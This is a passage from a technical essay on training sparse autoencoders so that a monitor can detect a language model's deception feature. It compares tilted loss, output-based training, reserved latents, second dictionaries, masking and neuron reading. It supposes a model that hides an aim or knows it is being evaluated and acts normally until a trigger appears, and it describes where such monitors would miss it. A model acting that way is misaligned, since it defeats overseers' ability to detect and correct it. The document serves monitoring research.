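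The clinical SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained on about 50 million tokens, explained 15% to 20% more of the variance in clinical text than Gemma Scope did at similar L0. Their latents include one for infectious mononucleosis, while the paper's examples from Gemma Scope include latents for the word "often" and for "a" and "an". The paper also cites Kissane and colleagues, who found in 2024 that SAEs trained on chats had features for refusing requests but SAEs trained on pretraining text did not. This is encouraging for the deception alarm, because refusal, like deception, happens in conversation.

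In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model, on queries and replies about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. To find relevant latents, they paired each query with a version rewritten to leave out the sensitive concept and looked for those that fired mainly on the original. They then used another model to explain what these latents respond to. The table compares dictionaries with about 20,000 latents at the same site in the model.

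| Active latents allowed | Reconstruction error | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

Beyond 200 active latents, reconstruction kept improving while the safety latents disappeared. Weng and colleagues suggest that safety concepts occupy a small part of the activation space, and that fewer latents point there as the directions spread out. The last row is an extreme case, since the activations have only 2,048 entries. The counts depend on the paper's thresholds. All these dictionaries were trained on the same kind of text, so the table shows the effect of L0 but gives little evidence of how much the selected text helped. The latents concern four sensitive subjects, none of which is deception by the model itself.

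### Giving more weight to badly reconstructed tokens

Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average loss of ordinary training with a tilted loss,

$$\tilde L(t) = \frac1t \log\left(\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right),$$

where $L_i$ is the SAE's loss on token $i$ in a batch of $N$. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the loss of the worst token. Each token influences the gradient in proportion to $e^{tL_i}$.

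Suppose the loss is 1 on 99.9% of tokens and 10 on the other 0.1%. In the ordinary average, the rare tokens carry 0.1% of the gradient weight. At $t = 1$, their share is

$$\frac{0.001\,e^{10}}{0.001\,e^{10} + 0.999\,e^{1}} = \frac{22.0}{22.0+2.7} \approx 89\%.$$

A tilted loss gives rare tokens more weight because their loss is high, so the operator doesn't need to know which tokens are rare. But noise and outliers can have a high loss too. If one token in 10,000 is garbled text with a loss of 15, the garbled tokens get 93% of the weight and the rare ones get about 6%. Training with a tilted loss could therefore allocate latents to corrupted web pages before it allocates any to deception.

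Working in batches also limits the tilt, which can multiply a token's weight by at most $N$, the number of tokens in the batch. A token has a weight of $1/N$ in an ordinary average and can have at most all the weight in its batch. In the physics experiments, $N$ was 4,096. In the earlier example of a width budget, a feature that occurs once in a million tokens needed a weight of 1,000, which is within this limit, but one that occurs once in a billion needed a million, which exceeds it. Even a boost of 1,000 requires the token's error to stand out, so a deception feature that carries 2% of its token's energy would gain almost nothing if other features leave much larger errors.

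Muhamed and colleagues first tested the method on a small model trained on children's stories, using 64 latents and a tilt of a billion, which makes the loss depend almost entirely on the token with the largest error in each batch. The largest errors and the errors on rare tokens fell, while the average error rose slightly. On physics text, adding a tilt to a specialised SAE also increased the share of rare words that at least one latent made the model more likely to write. This is indirect evidence of coverage, because a latent that promotes a word may not fire reliably on the concept.

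The tilted latents were broader, and a language model's explanations of them more accurately predicted when they would fire. The paper describes this as trading some precision for recall, so a detector based on these latents might catch more cases but also raise more false alarms. Large tilts can also make training slower and less stable.

### Measuring error at the model's output

A feature can contribute little to the activations and still change what the model writes. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore ran the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction. They trained the SAE to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones, as measured by KL divergence. A second version also penalised differences in later layers' activations, because the model might otherwise reach the same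 predictions through different computations. The table compares three dictionaries for GPT-2 small that increased the model's loss by similar amounts.

| What the SAE had to match | Active latents per token | Working latents |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 69 | 26,000 |
| Predictions | 28 | 22,000 |
| Predictions and later layers | 37 | 15,000 |

Training took about two to three and a half times as long. Some of the reduction in latents came from assigning fewer of them to directions that the model hardly uses. At one layer, the ordinary dictionary had a cluster of 593 latents pointing away from the direction along which activations vary most, while the version that also matched later layers had only 2. Braun and colleagues replaced the activation along this direction with its value from other text at every position after the first, and the model's predictions barely changed.

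In output-based training, a feature's value is roughly $p$ times how much leaving it out changes the model's predictions. Suppose a model gives a false answer with probability 95%, but would give it with probability 5% without its deception feature. Leaving the feature out changes the predictions by about 2.6 nats on that token, nearly twenty times the average loss increase in the table. Even if the feature carries only 2% of the token's energy, output-based training would rank it much higher than ordinary training does. But its value is still proportional to $p$, so a rare enough feature would still be left out of the dictionary.

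Output-based training would be worse at keeping a deception feature that doesn't yet affect what the model writes. A model might represent that it is under evaluation, or that it has a hidden aim, and write exactly what it would have written anyway until some trigger appears. If the training text never contains the trigger, omitting the feature leaves the predictions unchanged, so output-based training does not reward keeping it. Ordinary reconstruction training would at least reward keeping it according to its strength. Detecting such a feature is most useful before the harmful behaviour starts, when the feature may have no visible effect.

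*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* chooses which latents to carry over from one training run to the next by their effect on the next-token loss. It multiplies each latent's activation by the sensitivity of the loss along the latent's direction, and scores the latent by the 99th percentile of these values over all sampled tokens. It then keeps the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, this left a core of 197 latents. A latent that is active on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, however large its effect when it fires. Such rare latents can still form in the rest of the dictionary, but the rule never carries them over. Averaging each latent's effect over only the tokens on which it fires could protect them.

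### Reserving latents for labelled concepts

An operator who has labelled examples can reserve a latent for deception. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* for toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information in Llama 3 8B. During training, they penalised reserved latents that did not match their labels. On average, the best single latent then classified 86% of examples correctly, compared with 70% in an ordinary SAE, which needed an average of 41 latents to match the reserved ones. For toxicity the gain was smaller, from 69% to 78%, perhaps because toxicity covers several different things.

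The ordinary SAE is a weak baseline because it was trained without the labels. A reserved latent learns from labels to turn a weighted sum of the activation's entries into a number between 0 and 1, so it is a linear probe inside a dictionary, except that it also helps with reconstruction. Härle and colleagues note that labels may be scarce and that supervising many concepts quickly becomes impractical. Putting more weight on the labels also slightly worsened reconstruction.

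In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first trained an ordinary SAE and then assigned reserved latents to chosen concepts, because strong supervision from the start made training unstable. They also penalised correlations between reserved and free latents, so that the free latents would not also encode those concepts. They tested this on GPT-2 with questions about invented people, reserving latents for six relations such as birth city and university. Switching from one reserved latent to another changed the model's answer as intended in 94.8% of trials.

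Each question concerned exactly one of the six relations, but deception is absent from nearly every token, so a deception latent would also need many negative examples and a loss that allows "none of these". Yang and colleagues caution that the match between latents and concepts comes from their supervision and may not reflect how the model organises the information. A reserved deception latent that works on labelled lies is therefore weak evidence that the model has a single deception feature.

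### Adding a second dictionary

Fine-tuning a dictionary on new text can damage latents that an operator already relies on. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) avoided this by freezing the general SAE and training a small second SAE on its reconstruction error. For each of three domains, they added 1,024 latents, with about five active per token, and trained them on a billion tokens. The table gives the share of variance explained for Qwen 2.5 7B.

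| Text | General SAE | With the second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% |
| Russian | 46% | 73% |
| UN debates | 69% | 77% |

On general text, the figure changed by less than 1% of its value. Fine-tuning the whole SAE on UN debates did better on the debates, at 85%, but lowered explained variance on general text from 72% to 52%. Adding 1,024 latents to the old dictionary and training only those reached the same 77%, with three more active latents per token. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from extra latents and suitable text, and less from exactly how they are combined.

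Since the first dictionary is frozen, its latents fire as before, so alarms built on them keep working. The method suits omission, where the missing feature is in the residual, but does little for absorption, because the specific latents already reconstruct the cases that the general latent misses. Collecting a billion tokens of relevant deceptive text would also be much harder than collecting a billion tokens of Russian.

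### Breaking up features that occur together

Absorption and hedging both depend on features occurring together, so changing the text can reduce both problems. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced a random 30% of tokens with an ellipsis before the language model read the text. They trained nested SAEs, which already resist absorption, on the resulting activations. They measured absorption with a score that is higher when there is less of it. At an L0 of 20, the score rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. The benefit shrank at higher L0, and on Gemma it sometimes reversed. Explained variance fell by at most about one percentage point.

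Masking cannot separate a parent feature from a child feature that never occurs without it. "Short" starts with S whatever words surround it, so breaking up co-occurrence probably doesn't fully explain the spelling test results. Masking could also make rare features rarer. If a feature needs ten particular tokens in a row, only $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, of its occurrences survive intact. A lie in a long conversation probably has more redundant clues, but an operator should check that masking hasn't removed the examples most needed to train the dictionary.

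### Does this protect only against known dangers?

The main objection to these remedies is that the operator must know which features to keep. Someone who has never thought of a particular kind of deception cannot label it or search for it. This objection applies fully to reserved latents but less to some of the other methods.

| Remedy | What the operator must supply | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
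| Selected text | A few examples of a subject | Features common in similar text |
| Tilted loss | Nothing | Tokens with large errors, including noise |
| Output-based error | Nothing | Features that change predictions on the training text |
| Reserved latents | Labels for each concept | The labelled concepts |
| Second dictionary | Text from a domain | Features that the first dictionary missed there |
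| Masking | Nothing | Features that persist when the context changes |

A second dictionary can also be trained without choosing a domain. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains a series of SAEs, each on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. But on unselected text, the extra latents still go mainly to the most common missing features. The methods that need no examples don't rank features by how dangerous they are, so they help keep a feature for an unknown danger only if it also causes a large error or a visible effect.

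A better reply is to select training conversations by situation instead of by behaviour. An operator could collect conversations in which a model has a reason to mislead someone, such as negotiations or audits, without labelling any lies. If half of these conversations contained a lie like those in the earlier invented example, a feature active during lies would occur once in 40 tokens instead of once in 200,000. Even a small dictionary might then learn a latent for it, even if nobody had anticipated that kind of lie. Someone would still have to recognise the latent, and the selected data would not cover deception in situations that nobody thought to collect.

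When the operator does have labelled lies, they can train a plain linear probe on the same examples. The probe takes far less compute, doesn't use any of the dictionary's width, and usually did at least as well as SAE latents in the studies of deception and harmful intent. Narayanaswamy and colleagues also found that probes on raw activations outperformed probes on their improved latents when the test data came from a different source. A probe is therefore the better first choice for an alarm that detects a known kind of deception.

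The case for a dictionary is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* calls discovery without labels the clearest advantage of SAEs, and *Position* urges researchers to use them to discover unknowns. Probes trained on one kind of lie often failed on others, but a dictionary trained on suitable situations might reveal a new kind of lie, and the operator could then collect examples and train a probe for it.

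### Reading neurons directly

An operator can also avoid the width budget of a learned dictionary by reading the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used this result to trace which neurons contribute to a model's behaviour. Reading neurons requires no second training process that could drop a rare feature, so if the model has learned a neuron that matters once in a billion tokens, an operator can still read it.

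The model itself still had limited room for features during training, and a deception feature could be spread over many neurons or share one with another feature. Muhamed and colleagues also tried removing neurons instead of latents in the test with professors and nurses. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 41.5%, compared with 76.0% when they removed latents from general dictionaries, although this was in a language model with only 70 million parameters. An operator would still need examples of deception to find the right neurons and test whether they fire reliably.
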